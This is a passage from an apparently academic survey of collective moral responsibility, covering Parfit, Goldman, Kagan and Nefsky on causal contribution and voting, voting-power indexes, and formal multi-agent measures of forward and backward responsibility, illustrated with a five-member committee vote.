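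Parfit's best-known example is the Harmless Torturers. In the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers had one victim and turned a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim was in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. He thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days.

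One explanation of why each torturer acts wrongly is that he adds a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand victims, which adds up to as much as before. Parfit could accept this explanation, since he believed that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. But he also describes a day when only one torturer comes to work and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. This Single Torturer presses the button once, with the same effect as on any other day. Many people think he does nothing wrong. If they are right, the effects of pressing the button can't explain why it is wrong on ordinary days, and the explanation must involve the other torturers. In 1984 Parfit therefore preferred to appeal to what the group does.

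This requires a rule for who is in the group. The victim of the shooting would have lived if X and Y had both acted differently, but also if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. To exclude Astaire, Parfit says that the people who together do the harm are the *smallest* group who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently.

The rule works for the gunmen but not for the committee. Any two of the four supporters of U could have made A win by switching, so there are six smallest groups, and there is no reason to choose one over the others. If U had won by 3 to 2, there would have been three smallest groups, each with one person. The rule identifies a single group only when one vote is enough to adopt U.

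Parfit recognises this difficulty in a case where five people stand on a platform, though the weight of four would have lifted a hundred trapped miners to safety. He says that all five together save the miners, although there is no single smallest group that could have saved them. His solution is that someone who believes a group doing good is already large enough has no moral reason to join it. If we apply the same rule to harm, a member who knew that three others would vote for U had no moral reason to stay out, and this brings back the defence we wanted to reject.

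Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, reports that Parfit conceded in 1986 that his membership rules fail because they exclude the acts he had introduced them to capture. She asks why a torturer can't say, "My act makes no difference, so it isn't part of the set that does." Listing the members wouldn't be enough to answer him. We also need to know what membership consists in and why it should make anyone's act wrong.

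The philosopher Christopher Kutz, whose view Nefsky discusses, answers that people act together when each *intends* to do their part in a joint project, and that each then has to answer for what the project does. Suppose two people go on a picnic, and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other fetches the drinks. The second person did nothing wrong but still owes the gardener some response. Kutz's view would cover four committee members who campaigned for U together. It fits less well if each of them voted for U to collect a fee, knowing that U would win anyway. Nefsky makes the same point about a torturer who turns the dial for fifty dollars. Since the picnicker is accountable without being at fault, participation alone doesn't show that anybody should have voted differently.

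In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) abandons his earlier appeal to groups. He says that the mistake was his own and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. To decide who belongs to a group that does harm, we have to ask whose acts had real effects, which brings us back to individual acts.

In his new account of the gunmen, Parfit distinguishes what would be wrong given all the facts from what is wrong given what the person had reason to believe. Given all the facts, the two acted wrongly together, though neither did individually. But if neither knew about the other, each had reason to believe that his shot would kill someone who would otherwise have lived, so each acted wrongly in the sense that matters for blame. Parfit also denies that blame is a fixed quantity to be divided between them.

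The draft also covers a voter who expects the bad option to win. Voting against it can't make the outcome worse, and will make it better if enough others do the same. So if there is any chance that enough others will, and voting against it has no downside, one ought to vote against it. This argument applies to everyone except a member who was certain of the others' votes, and Parfit says that whether such a member is to blame may depend on their motives.

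### Goldman's tug-of-war

Alvin Goldman keeps the connection between responsibility and causation but denies that a cause has to make a difference. *Why Citizens Should Vote* (Goldman 1999) is mainly about citizens' moral reasons for voting, as distinct from self-interested ones. According to Wikisum's *Goldman*, an online summary, he models an election as a tug-of-war. A vote for Jones pulls the rope towards Jones's victory, a vote against pulls it the other way, and an abstention doesn't pull at all. If Jones wins by 60 to 40, all sixty supporters pulled the rope in the direction it moved, although it would have moved that way without any one of them.

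*Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), a blog post, separates two claims in Goldman's argument. The first is that every vote for the winner helps cause the victory, however large the majority. The second is that people are morally responsible for outcomes they help cause in this way, so they earn credit for supporting good parties and opposing bad ones.

On Goldman's account, the four supporters of U contributed because they pulled towards U, while the dissenter, who pulled against it, did not. Goldman doesn't need to identify a smallest group to reach this result, but he does need a standard for which result is bad. According to Wikisum's summary, the objectively best candidate is the one whose election would have the results that a majority of citizens rank highest. A voter can therefore be at fault for an honest mistake about what most people want.

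Abstention is harder to account for because an abstainer exerts no force, yet Goldman holds that people can be blameworthy for abstaining. We can reconcile these claims by treating abstention as an omission and applying the NESS test. Suppose a committee of nine adopts U if it gets more votes than A. Four members vote for U, one votes for A, and four abstain. No abstention was pivotal, since one more vote for A would have made the result 4–2. But the four votes for U and any two of the abstentions were together sufficient for U to win, because they left at most three people to vote for A. Without one of those two abstentions, a 4–4 tie would have been possible. Each abstention was therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, which makes it a cause under the NESS test.

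Tiefensee makes a related argument in *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*. It relies on the philosopher J. L. Mackie's idea of an INUS condition, which is close to the NESS test. An INUS condition is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result.

Critics have questioned whether Goldman's broader notion of a cause can support moral conclusions. Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Voting and Causal Responsibility*, observe that in a one-vote victory each winning voter can be said to have "brought about" the result, because it depended on each of their votes. When the majority is larger, the result does not depend on any single vote, so this reason no longer applies. *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* grants that the extra votes are causal contributions but doubts that this matters morally.

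Parfit's miners case supports the doubt. Suppose four people are ready to step onto a platform, which is enough to save a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people elsewhere. By joining, the fifth person would become part of the cause of a hundred rescues, but the ten would die. Contributing to a good result is therefore not worth much in itself. The case also counts against using shares of the outcome to decide what to do, since the fifth person's share from joining would be twenty lives, more than the ten they could save elsewhere.

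This is a strong objection to Goldman's account as a reason to vote. It is weaker against the account as a description of what voters have done, because the fifth person on the platform did help lift the miners, even if doing so was unwise. In the committee case, Goldman can therefore say that the four supporters contributed to U's victory, but he still needs an argument that they are responsible for it.

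Recent work builds on Goldman's idea. Mladenović and Vasić (2024), in *A New Solution to the Rational Voter Paradox*, use partial causal contribution to explain why a rational person might vote despite almost no chance of deciding the election. According to *On the Moral Duties of Voters* (2024), voters take part in the causal chain that shapes a country's laws, and their most fundamental duty is to look beyond the impact of their single vote.

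### Kagan on the chance of making a difference

Kagan accepts that consequentialists should care about the difference an act makes. But people rarely know beforehand whether their act will make a difference, so he thinks they should consider the *expected* difference, which is the sum of the possible effects weighted by their probabilities.

His main example is buying chicken from a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect is one chicken's suffering. The same reasoning applies to other thresholds. If an act has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering 1,000 units of harm, its expected harm is 1 unit. If the act also brings the person a benefit worth 0.2 units, its expected net harm is 0.8 units, and a consequentialist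 should condemn it.

Kagan points out that whether a customer makes a difference depends on the total number of sales, not on the customer's place in the queue. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, each of them, not just the 25th, could have prevented the order by staying away. If 67 people do, none of them could have prevented either of the two orders, because 66 sales would still have triggered both. Whether a vote makes a difference likewise depends on the total.

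In a vote, the chance of being pivotal and the size of the harm don't cancel out so neatly. A committee member who thinks each of the other four is equally likely to vote either way has, as before, a 6/16 chance of being pivotal. If U would do 1,000 units of harm, a vote for U does 375 units of expected harm.

Parfit had made a similar calculation for an American presidential election. He put the chance of casting the deciding vote in a large marginal state at about one in a hundred million, when there were two hundred million Americans. The expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is then twice the average benefit to each American of that candidate winning, so voting is worthwhile if that average is more than half the burden of voting. He argued that such small chances should not be ignored, just as a nuclear engineer would clearly be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million daily risk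 of catastrophe from each of a reactor's many components.

Kagan acknowledges a limit to his argument. Suppose a reliable source tells a customer that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. The customer then knows that one more purchase won't change the order, so its expected harm is zero, and Kagan accepts that consequentialists can't object to it on the ground of expected harm. Likewise, a member who knew for certain that three others would vote for U did no expected harm by also voting for U.

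### Nefsky's objections

The expected-difference argument needs a threshold at which one more act changes the outcome. In *The problem of collective impact*, Asker (2023) explains why Nefsky doubts that there always is one. In a case adapted from Parfit, ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand others suffering from thirst in the desert. Each pint gives each thirsty person one extra drop, too little to notice. If there is no number of drops at which one more relieves anybody's thirst, the chance that a given pint makes a difference is zero rather than small.

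Kagan argues that many acts cannot together cause pain if no single act changes how the victim feels. A torture machine might have a thousand switches. Asked about being in pain, the victim says "no" when all the switches are off and "yes" when all are on. If no switch changed how the victim felt, the answer could never change from "no" to "yes". At least one switch must therefore make a difference, even if the victim would miss it when comparing the two states directly. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) also argues that philosophers misdescribe these cases, in which either many of the acts make very small differences or a few trigger large ones. Nefsky is not convinced that every such case has a sharp boundary.

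This dispute matters less for voting than for thirst or pollution, because a voting rule sets an exact threshold, which here is three votes to adopt U. Vague boundaries would matter only if the harm also depended on the margin, for instance if a large majority encouraged the factory to dump more waste.

Nefsky's other objection does apply to votes. Even where there is a threshold, the expected difference may be too small to give anyone much reason to act. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against Kagan and Parfit that expected consequences don't solve the problem. One reason, as *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains, is that supply chains contain buffers, such as spare stock. Someone who knows about the buffers may be confident that sales are far from any point where one purchase would matter. If the chance of triggering 1,000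 units of harm is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is only 0.01 units, which a benefit of 0.2 units easily outweighs. Similarly, opinion polls can make someone confident that one vote won't matter in a district that one party always wins by a wide margin.

Some philosophers accept this result. According to *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), if everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever I do, a moral theory is right to excuse me, and the others are at fault. This is reasonable for a member who opposes U and stays at home because the vote is lost. It sounds much less reasonable from the four supporters, each of whom would be using the other three as an excuse. The post allows for this by treating inefficacy as a real problem for a theory only when people who all follow it correctly could together cause the harm.

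### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution, in *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016), is to distinguish helping to bring about an outcome from making a difference to it, which the no-difference argument equates. She argues that an act can do the first without the second. She suggests that many Americans who planned to vote for Hillary Clinton thought their vote would do something towards getting her elected, without imagining that it would decide the result, and she thinks they were getting something right.

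However, not every causal contribution helps. Suppose the passengers on a sinking ship scoop out water with buckets, but infallible pumps will start automatically if the passengers don't finish in time. Their scooping may save the ship, but it is superfluous because the pumps would have kept the ship afloat anyway.

According to Asker, an act is non-superfluous if, when the person acts, two outcomes are both possible. The outcome might not occur, at least partly because too few people act the same way, or it might occur, at least partly because enough people do. If the outcome then occurs and the act is part of its cause, the act helped.

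In a secret ballot, both conditions hold for every supporter of U, since U could still win or lose when they vote. All four therefore helped to adopt it. But if the members vote aloud in turn and the first three choose U, U has already won when the fourth supporter votes, so that vote doesn't help. The final result is 4–1 either way. Braham and van Hees's share gives the fourth supporter the same value in both cases, and so does Chockler and Halpern's formula when applied only to the votes and the result.

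Nefsky also thinks that these obligations are *imperfect*, a term she takes from Kant. Someone who can help to limit climate change must refrain from driving and flying often enough, but not on every occasion. Whether people meet this obligation depends on their choices over time, and she thinks it is usually a mistake to judge one act in isolation. For elections, this suggests looking at a person's voting record rather than a single ballot.

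Nefsky judges other accounts by whether they identify a reason to act that minor inconvenience can't outweigh, do so in all the relevant cases, and connect that reason properly to the outcome. Asker argues that Nefsky's own account, which appeals to helping, fails by these standards. In *What is the point of helping?*, James Fanciullo argues that her account gives problematic results in some cases, which may mean that we have no reason to help in any. He thinks that even if we sometimes have a reason to act when we can't make a difference, it can't be the one Nefsky identifies.

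### What a measure should depend on

The positions differ on what information about the other voters a measure of responsibility should use. The table applies each position to one supporter of U, assuming a secret ballot in which the others were equally likely to vote either way and U would do 1,000 units of harm.

| Position | U wins 3–2 | U wins 4–1 | U loses 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only making a difference counts | responsible | not responsible | no harm occurred |
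| Goldman's tug-of-war | contributed | contributed | no harm occurred |
| Kagan: expected difference | 375 units | 375 units | 375 units |
| Nefsky's helping | helped | helped | could have helped |
| Parfit in 1988: blame | the same | the same | the same |

Someone who thinks a vote contributes to harm only if it made a difference has to know how the others actually voted, and so does anyone who uses Chockler and Halpern's graded measure.

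In Goldman's model, a vote exerts the same force however the others vote. A measure that closely followed this model would need only the member's own vote and the result, and would give a supporter the same value in a 3–2 vote as in a 4–1 vote. One can therefore agree with Goldman that superfluous votes are contributions and still reject Braham and van Hees's shares, which shrink as the majority grows.

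Kagan's account depends on how the others might have voted and how likely each possibility was, which is also the starting point for measures based on risk. Nefsky's account depends on the possibilities and what actually happened, but not on probabilities. It distinguishes votes that helped from votes that did not, but does not measure how much they helped.

On Parfit's later view, a member's blame depends on what they were trying to do and had reason to believe, so a failed attempt to adopt U is as blameworthy as a successful one. Judging blame this way requires neither the other members' actual votes nor the full range of ways they might have voted. Parfit recognised that our ordinary reactions are different. Someone who has left a baby in the bath and is running back upstairs feels that how badly they have acted depends on what they will find. He thought we should try to change such reactions.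 Anyone who trusts them instead needs a measure that depends on whether U won. Expected difference alone does not, since it assigns a supporter of U 375 units even when U loses.

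## Forward responsibility as the ability to prevent an outcome

Before the committee votes, no one has contributed to adopting U, but every member has some ability to prevent it. How much depends on what "able to prevent" means. There are three common readings:

- *Guaranteed prevention*: the member has an option that keeps U from winning whatever the others do.
- *Possible pivotality*: in at least one scenario, the member's choice settles whether U wins.
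- *Probable pivotality*: the member's ability is the probability that their choice will settle it.

When five members vote under majority rule, one member's vote decides the outcome only if the other four split evenly. The member therefore scores 0 for guaranteed prevention, but 1 for possible pivotality because an even split can occur. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, the member scores 3/8 for probable pivotality.

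*Guaranteed prevention* is common in recent work on AI. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) illustrates it with the uncle of one of its authors, who braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time. No action by its driver would have prevented the collision, so the driver is not responsible for it.

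Under the same reading, almost no one in a larger group is responsible. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), none of three polluting factories has a strategy that guarantees that the fish in all three lakes survive, so none is responsible when fish die. The result depends on how one describes the harm. If the harm is the death of the fish in Lake B, one factory could have avoided it by dumping its waste into Lake A. Similarly, no committee member can guarantee that U loses, but each can guarantee that if U wins, it wins without their vote.

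*Possible pivotality* errs in the other direction by giving the same score of 1 to a member of a committee of five and a voter in an electorate of a hundred million. Only a *dummy*, a voter whose vote can never change the result, scores 0. An example is a small shareholder in a company where someone else owns more than half the shares. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) requires every measure of voting power to give 0 to dummies and to nobody else. Possible pivotality therefore identifies who has any power, but we need another measure to determine how much they have.

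### The probability of being pivotal

Suppose a member faces an even number of other voters, 2*m*. Under majority rule, the member is pivotal only if the others split *m* to *m*. If the others vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, all 2^(2*m*) combinations of their votes are equally likely. The probability of an even split is then

(2*m*)! / (*m*! × *m*! × 2^(2*m*)).

With five voters, *m* is 2, which gives the 3/8 above. With 11 voters, *m* is 5, and the probability is 252/1,024, or about 0.25.

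This probability is the absolute Penrose–Banzhaf measure of voting power, which is not divided by the total for all members. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) uses a standard approximation for factorials to show that the probability falls surprisingly slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters, so an electorate four times as large halves each voter's chance. The number of votes for U among the others typically differs from half by an amount that grows with the square root of their number. An even split is still the most likely single result, but as the electorate grows, more and more other results become almost as likely.

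The square-root rule fails if opinion is lopsided. If each voter independently chooses U with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the probability that the other voters split evenly is multiplied by 0.96 for every pair of them. The reduction is slight in a small committee, but it makes a tie almost impossible in a large electorate.

It also fails if voters share an unknown leaning. Suppose everyone has the same probability of choosing U, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Every possible number of votes for U among the others is then equally likely. Four others can cast zero to four votes for U, so an even split has probability 1/5. With *n* voters in total, the probability is 1/*n*.

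| Voters | Independent, each 50% for U | Independent, each 60% for U | Unknown shared leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.346 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 0.246 | 0.201 | 0.091 |
| 101 | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1,001 | 0.025 | 0.00000000003 | 0.001 |

Kirsch and Langner (2012) explain in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* that Philip Straffin had already connected the shared-leaning model with another power index, by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik. Their index counts how often a given voter is the first to secure the result when the voters are lined up in every possible order.

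Kirsch and Langner also study voters who influence each other, using a model from the physics of magnets. When the influence is weak, the expected winning margin grows with the square root of the electorate's size. When the influence exceeds a certain strength, the margin grows in proportion to the electorate's size, as one would expect when people follow a crowd. But correlation can also make a voter more powerful. If the other four committee members form two pairs that always vote against each other, the fifth member is pivotal every time.

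*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi 2004) tested the coin-toss model on American and European elections and rejected it. The probability of a decisive vote was roughly proportional to 1/*n*, not to 1/√*n* as the model predicts. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin 2012) used state-by-state forecasts from a week before the 2008 American presidential election to estimate the chance that a single vote would decide the national result. The chance was highest in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million. This is ten times the figure Parfit had assumed for a large marginal state.

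### Is voting power a moral measure?

The Penrose–Banzhaf value is an *a priori* measure, meaning it depends only on the voting rule and not on what anyone is known to want. This is an advantage for judging whether a rule gives members equal power. It also makes the value somewhat appealing as a measure of responsibility, because members cannot lower their own values by predicting how their colleagues will vote.

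But a coin-toss model is itself a prediction about how the others will vote. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, point out that power indexes depend on statistical models of voting, although people often treat them as mathematical definitions. *Voting in the European Union* stresses that the Banzhaf index measures only potential voting power, not actual voting power. If three members have irrevocably promised to vote for U, a fourth still has an a priori value of 3/8 but can no longer affect the result by voting. An a priori value may be useful for deciding which members should read the papers and turn up to meetings, but it is a poor guide to what this member can do today.

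A probability can also understate someone's responsibility. Suppose U needs a majority that includes the chair, so the chair can always block it. If the other four members toss coins, the chair is pivotal with probability only 11/16, because U fails regardless of the chair's vote when fewer than two of them vote for it. It would be odd to say that the chair is only 11/16 able to prevent U, so guaranteed prevention seems the better reading for people with a veto.

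Abizadeh and Vetta reject the assumption that only pivotal votes have any effect. Their Recursive Measure gives a voter 1 for a pivotal vote, 0 for being on the losing side and something in between for a superfluous vote on the winning side. The intermediate value is the average of the voter's values in all the cases that result from switching one winning vote to the other side without changing the outcome. When U wins by 4 to 1, any of the four votes for U can be switched. A given supporter becomes pivotal in three of the resulting cases and is on the losing side in the fourth, so the value is 3/4. In a 5–0 vote it is 3/5. Averaging over all the ways five people can vote gives each member a power of 0.6, compared with a Penrose–Banzhaf value of 0.375. A forward measure can therefore be an average of backward ones, and anyone who regards superfluous votes as contributions has a reason to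 prefer the Recursive Measure to the Penrose–Banzhaf value.

### Minimal preventing coalitions

No single member can guarantee that U loses, but any three can by all voting for A. Bulling and Dastani (2013), in *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings*, apply guaranteed prevention to groups in this way. A *minimal preventing coalition* has a joint action that prevents the outcome whatever everyone else does, and no smaller group within it has such an action. Bulling and Dastani call such a coalition "weakly responsible", and "responsible" only if every group able to prevent the outcome contains it. Each of the committee's ten trios is a minimal preventing coalition, so none of them is responsible in the stronger sense.

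Some people may belong to every minimal preventing coalition. Bulling and Dastani call them the most responsible coalition, since nobody can guarantee that the outcome is prevented without them. The committee has no such people, because every member is replaceable. If stopping U required the chair and any one other member, the chair alone would be the most responsible coalition.

Being able to avoid an outcome means having a response that prevents it, whatever the others do. This is weaker than being able to guarantee that the outcome does not occur. For example, two people walking towards each other in a corridor collide if both step to the same side. Each can avoid the collision in this sense, because whichever side the other steps to, stepping to the opposite side prevents it. Neither can guarantee that they won't collide, because each has to choose without knowing what the other will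 do.

### Structural and functional degrees

The members of a preventing coalition have some responsibility even if they cannot prevent the outcome alone. Yazdanpanah and Dastani, in *Quantified Group Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose two ways to measure it. A group's *structural degree* is the largest share it has of the membership of any minimal preventing coalition:

structural degree of *C* = maximum, over all minimal preventing coalitions *M*, of (number of members of *M* who are in *C*) / (number of members of *M*).

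In the committee of five, one member has degree 1/3, two together have 2/3, and three have 1.

Yazdanpanah and Dastani's example is a ten-member congress of two Greens, three Republicans and five Democrats. A bill needs six votes to pass, and each party votes as a bloc. The Democrats can stop the bill alone, and so can the Greens and Republicans together, so these are the two minimal preventing coalitions. The Greens make up two of the five members of the second coalition, which gives them a structural degree of 2/5. The Republicans have 3/5, and the Democrats have 1.

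Yazdanpanah and Dastani defend the difference between the two smaller parties by saying that a lobby group with limited resources would rather invest in the Republicans. This makes sense if the lobby has to persuade legislators one by one. But if the parties vote as blocs, the Greens and the Republicans have the same power, because each can stop the bill only with the other's help. The Penrose–Banzhaf value for the three blocs is 1/4 for the Greens, 1/4 for the Republicans and 3/4 for the Democrats. The structural degree measures how much of a preventing coalition a group already makes up, which may not match what the group can do.

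Oddly, the measure also gives every group degree 1 when an outcome is impossible, because the empty group can then "prevent" it. Yazdanpanah and Dastani accept this and say that the measure does not apply to such cases.

The *functional degree* is about power that a group may acquire later:

functional degree of *C* = 1 / (ℓ + 1),

where ℓ is the smallest number of moves after which *C* could be a minimal preventing coalition. If it never could be, the degree is 0. Suppose the bill would allow the president to start a war. The Democrats already have the power to stop the war, so ℓ = 0 and their degree is 1. So is that of the Greens and Republicans together. The president becomes able to stop it one move later, if congress approves, and has degree 1/2. The Greens alone and the Republicans alone have degree 0.

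The president's value of 1/2 is hard to accept as a measure of ability, because the president can guarantee from the start that no war occurs, by planning to refuse the consent it requires. The value results from considering only one move at a time. Adding people to a group can also lower its functional degree, though never its structural degree. For example, the president and the Greens together have functional degree 0 because they are never a *minimal* preventing coalition.

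### What people need to know

*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) gives a later definition that covers more than one move and accounts for what agents know. A group has forward responsibility for an outcome if it is a minimal group with a *uniform* strategy that guarantees prevention. A uniform strategy prescribes the same act throughout each information set.

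In one example, four community leaders, N, E, W and S, visit a king. N and E reach the king's cup first, with pills containing 1 and 3 grams of poison. W and S follow with pills containing 3 and 5 grams of an antidote, without knowing what is in the cup. Each gram of antidote neutralises a gram of poison, but 4 grams of either left over are fatal. All four drop their pills into the wine, and the king dies because 4 grams of antidote are left over.

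W and S could have saved the king if W had dropped the antidote and S had not. This would have worked whatever N and E did, so W and S did not need to know the others' actions. N and W could have saved the king by both holding back, but only if E dropped the poison, which they had no way of knowing. Yazdanpanah and colleagues therefore do not count N and W as a responsible group. Knowledge alone would not have been enough, because if E had held back and S had not, the king would have died whatever N and W did.

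A simpler case shows the difference between having the power to prevent an outcome and knowing how to. A chair must reject one of two motions in sealed envelopes without knowing which one is U. The chair could guarantee that U fails if the envelopes were open. Because they are sealed, neither choice guarantees this, so the chair scores 0 for guaranteed prevention. The chair still scores 1 for possible pivotality, and has a 1/2 chance of rejecting U if U is equally likely to be in either envelope.

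Bulling and Dastani agree that it may be unfair to hold a group responsible if its members did not know that they could prevent the outcome. But if ignorance excused them, people could avoid responsibility by choosing not to find out. If the chair could have opened the envelopes, the decision tree should include that option, and the chair would again have a strategy that is guaranteed to prevent the outcome.

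Yazdanpanah and colleagues define backward responsibility in almost the same way. After a harm has occurred, a group is responsible if it had forward responsibility at some earlier point. The definition does not depend on how the members actually voted. Six of the ten trios that could have stopped U include the dissenter, and those six also count as responsible. Baier, Funke and Majumdar have proved a theorem linking their own forward and backward notions.

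### Choosing with responsibility in mind

One can also use backward responsibility before acting, by asking what one might later have to answer for. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, distinguish three kinds of responsibility for an outcome that was not inevitable:

- *Active*: the agent's own actions guaranteed the outcome.
- *Passive*: the outcome occurred, and the agent could have prevented it, given what everyone else did.
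- *Contributive*: the agent belonged to a group whose actions guaranteed the outcome, and the actions of the rest of the group would not have guaranteed it.

Suppose three people push a car off a cliff, and two would have been enough. Nobody is actively or passively responsible, but all three are contributively responsible, as they would be causes under the NESS test. The same is true of the four supporters of U in the 4–1 vote. If U had won by 3 to 2, its supporters would have been passively as well as contributively responsible.

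An agent *anticipates* responsibility if their plan would make them responsible in at least one possible course of events. A member who plans to vote for U anticipates passive responsibility, because the others might split evenly, but a member who plans to vote for A does not. Parker and colleagues prove that an agent anticipates contributive responsibility exactly when they anticipate passive responsibility. So if a member's vote might turn out to be a superfluous contribution to U, it might also turn out to be pivotal.

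Anticipation can also help people coordinate. If everyone chooses a plan under which they do not anticipate passive responsibility for a harm, the harm does not occur unless it was inevitable. In the committee, all five members then vote for A without talking to each other. Avoiding only active responsibility would not have this effect. All five could vote for U without being actively responsible, because no single vote guarantees that U wins.

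However, there may be no safe plan. In the corridor, stepping to either side may lead to a collision that stepping to the other side would have prevented. A plan that is safe for one outcome may also be unsafe for another. At a junction, a driver who always waits can never be responsible for a collision, but if every driver always waits, nobody crosses and each is actively responsible for failing to get across.

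Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, therefore consider agents with several values, ranked by importance. They also let an agent answer "you should have done *X* instead" with the excuse that *X* would have turned out worse if the others had acted differently. They call responsibility without such an excuse *weak responsibility*.

They connect these notions with two standard ideas from decision theory. *Regret* is the difference between what the agent achieved and the best they could have achieved, given what the others did. A strategy is *non-dominated* if no alternative is at least as good in every case and better in some. Parker and colleagues prove that

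1. a strategy minimises anticipated passive responsibility if and only if it minimises the worst possible regret;
2. a strategy minimises anticipated weak responsibility if and only if it is non-dominated;
3. some strategy always does both.

They summarise this by saying that non-dominated, regret-minimising strategies minimise an agent's "expected degree of responsibility". Here "expected" means foreseen in the worst case, not averaged by probability, and the "degree" is a ranking of sets of values, not a number.

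If a member cares only about preventing U, voting for A satisfies both conditions. Suppose the member has also promised a colleague to vote for U, and cares about keeping the promise, but less than about preventing U. Neither vote then dominates the other. Voting for A is better if the others split evenly. Otherwise the result is fixed, and voting for U is better because it keeps the promise. The member would have an excuse either way. But voting for A minimises the worst regret, because breaking the promise without changing the result is less bad than letting the harm happen.

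This seems right for a committee, but in a national election the same reasoning would require breaking the promise for a 1 in 10 million chance of making a difference. Parker and colleagues acknowledge the problem. A strategy with a worse worst case may do much better overall, but their model includes no information about how likely other people's choices are.

Newer work adds probabilities. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that weigh expected reward against the responsibility they may incur, such as a vehicle that weighs a shorter journey against responsibility for a collision. In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) present a logic that combines probability with strategic power, time and knowledge. Heitzig and Hiller also measure ability in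 units of probability, but they do not assign probabilities to people's choices.

### Ability, duty and cost

Being able to prevent a harm doesn't mean that one has to. In an example from Bulling and Dastani, two drivers will crash if both drive on, and a relative of one driver could prevent the crash by poisoning that driver beforehand. Each of the three people could alone guarantee that there is no crash, so each is a minimal preventing coalition. By this definition, a relative who doesn't poison the driver is as responsible for the crash as the two drivers.

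Bulling and Dastani accept this result because they do not intend the notion to have moral content. They use "forward-looking" for obligations, as do van de Poel and Sand, and Parker and colleagues. Yazdanpanah and colleagues leave obligations to future work. If forward responsibility means having an obligation, the measures discussed so far capture only a precondition of it.

One reply is that ability is still worth measuring, even if it is only a precondition for having a duty. It makes little sense to require people to prevent something they cannot affect, so a measure of ability identifies who could have a duty, and we can then use an ethical theory to decide which of them do. This approach is reasonable as long as nobody treats the measure as the ethical conclusion.

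Another reply is to leave unacceptable options out of the decision tree. If poisoning is not an option, the relative cannot prevent the crash and has no responsibility for it. But the measure would depend on a moral judgement, made before the calculation, about which options are unacceptable. Leaving options out also works badly when the losses they involve vary in size. A committee member who would lose a day's pay by opposing U can still oppose it, and so can one who would lose their job, though with more difficulty.

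Ranked values handle the poisoning case better. If not poisoning people ranks above preventing a crash, the relative gave up a less important value for a more important one. In Parker and colleagues' 2024 model, this does not count against the relative at all. But a committee member who values their job more than a clean river could use the same argument, because the model takes each agent's ranking as given. Rejecting that excuse requires a standard for which sacrifices a person *should* be willing to make, and none of these measures of ability can provide one.

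## Responsibility of coalitions, and its division among their members

Any three of the five committee members can guarantee that U loses, but no two can. Assigning each member a degree of responsibility means dividing up a power that only groups have. Baier and colleagues first decide which coalitions are responsible for an outcome, then calculate each person's share using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Both steps use a decision tree in which every path ends with the outcome either occurring or not occurring.

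### Three ways for a coalition to be responsible

Baier and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a small game. Player 1 chooses between two modes. In blind mode, players 2 and 3 each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. In open mode, player 3 sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses heads or tails. The harm occurs if the two sides differ.

A coalition is *forward responsible* if it is a minimal preventing coalition, meaning that it can guarantee that the harm does not occur and no smaller group within it can. Player 3 is not forward responsible alone, because player 3 can only guess in blind mode. Players 1 and 3 are forward responsible together, because player 1 can choose open mode and player 3 can copy the coin. Players 2 and 3 are also forward responsible together, because they can agree on heads in case player 1 chooses blind mode.

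A coalition is *strategically backward responsible* for a harm that has occurred if, at some point on the actual path, it could still have guaranteed that the harm would not happen, given what its members knew. Again, the coalition must not contain a smaller group that meets this condition. If the coin in open mode shows heads and player 3 chooses tails, player 3 alone is responsible. If the mismatch occurs in blind mode, two coalitions are responsible, one made up of players 1 and 3 and the other of players 2 and 3.

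A coalition is *causally backward responsible* if a different strategy would have let it prevent the harm, given everyone else's strategies and the outcomes of the chance events on the path, and no smaller coalition within it could have done so. Suppose player 1 chose blind mode, player 2 chose heads and player 3 chose tails, but player 3 would have copied the coin in open mode. Each player could then have prevented the mismatch alone, players 2 and 3 by choosing the other side and player 1 by choosing open mode. None of them knew this at the time, but the definition treats a coalition as if it could have guessed correctly what the others would do.

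Every strategically responsible coalition contains a causally responsible one. If a group could have prevented the harm whatever the others did, it could also have prevented it given what they actually did. The reverse is false, as the mismatch in blind mode shows.

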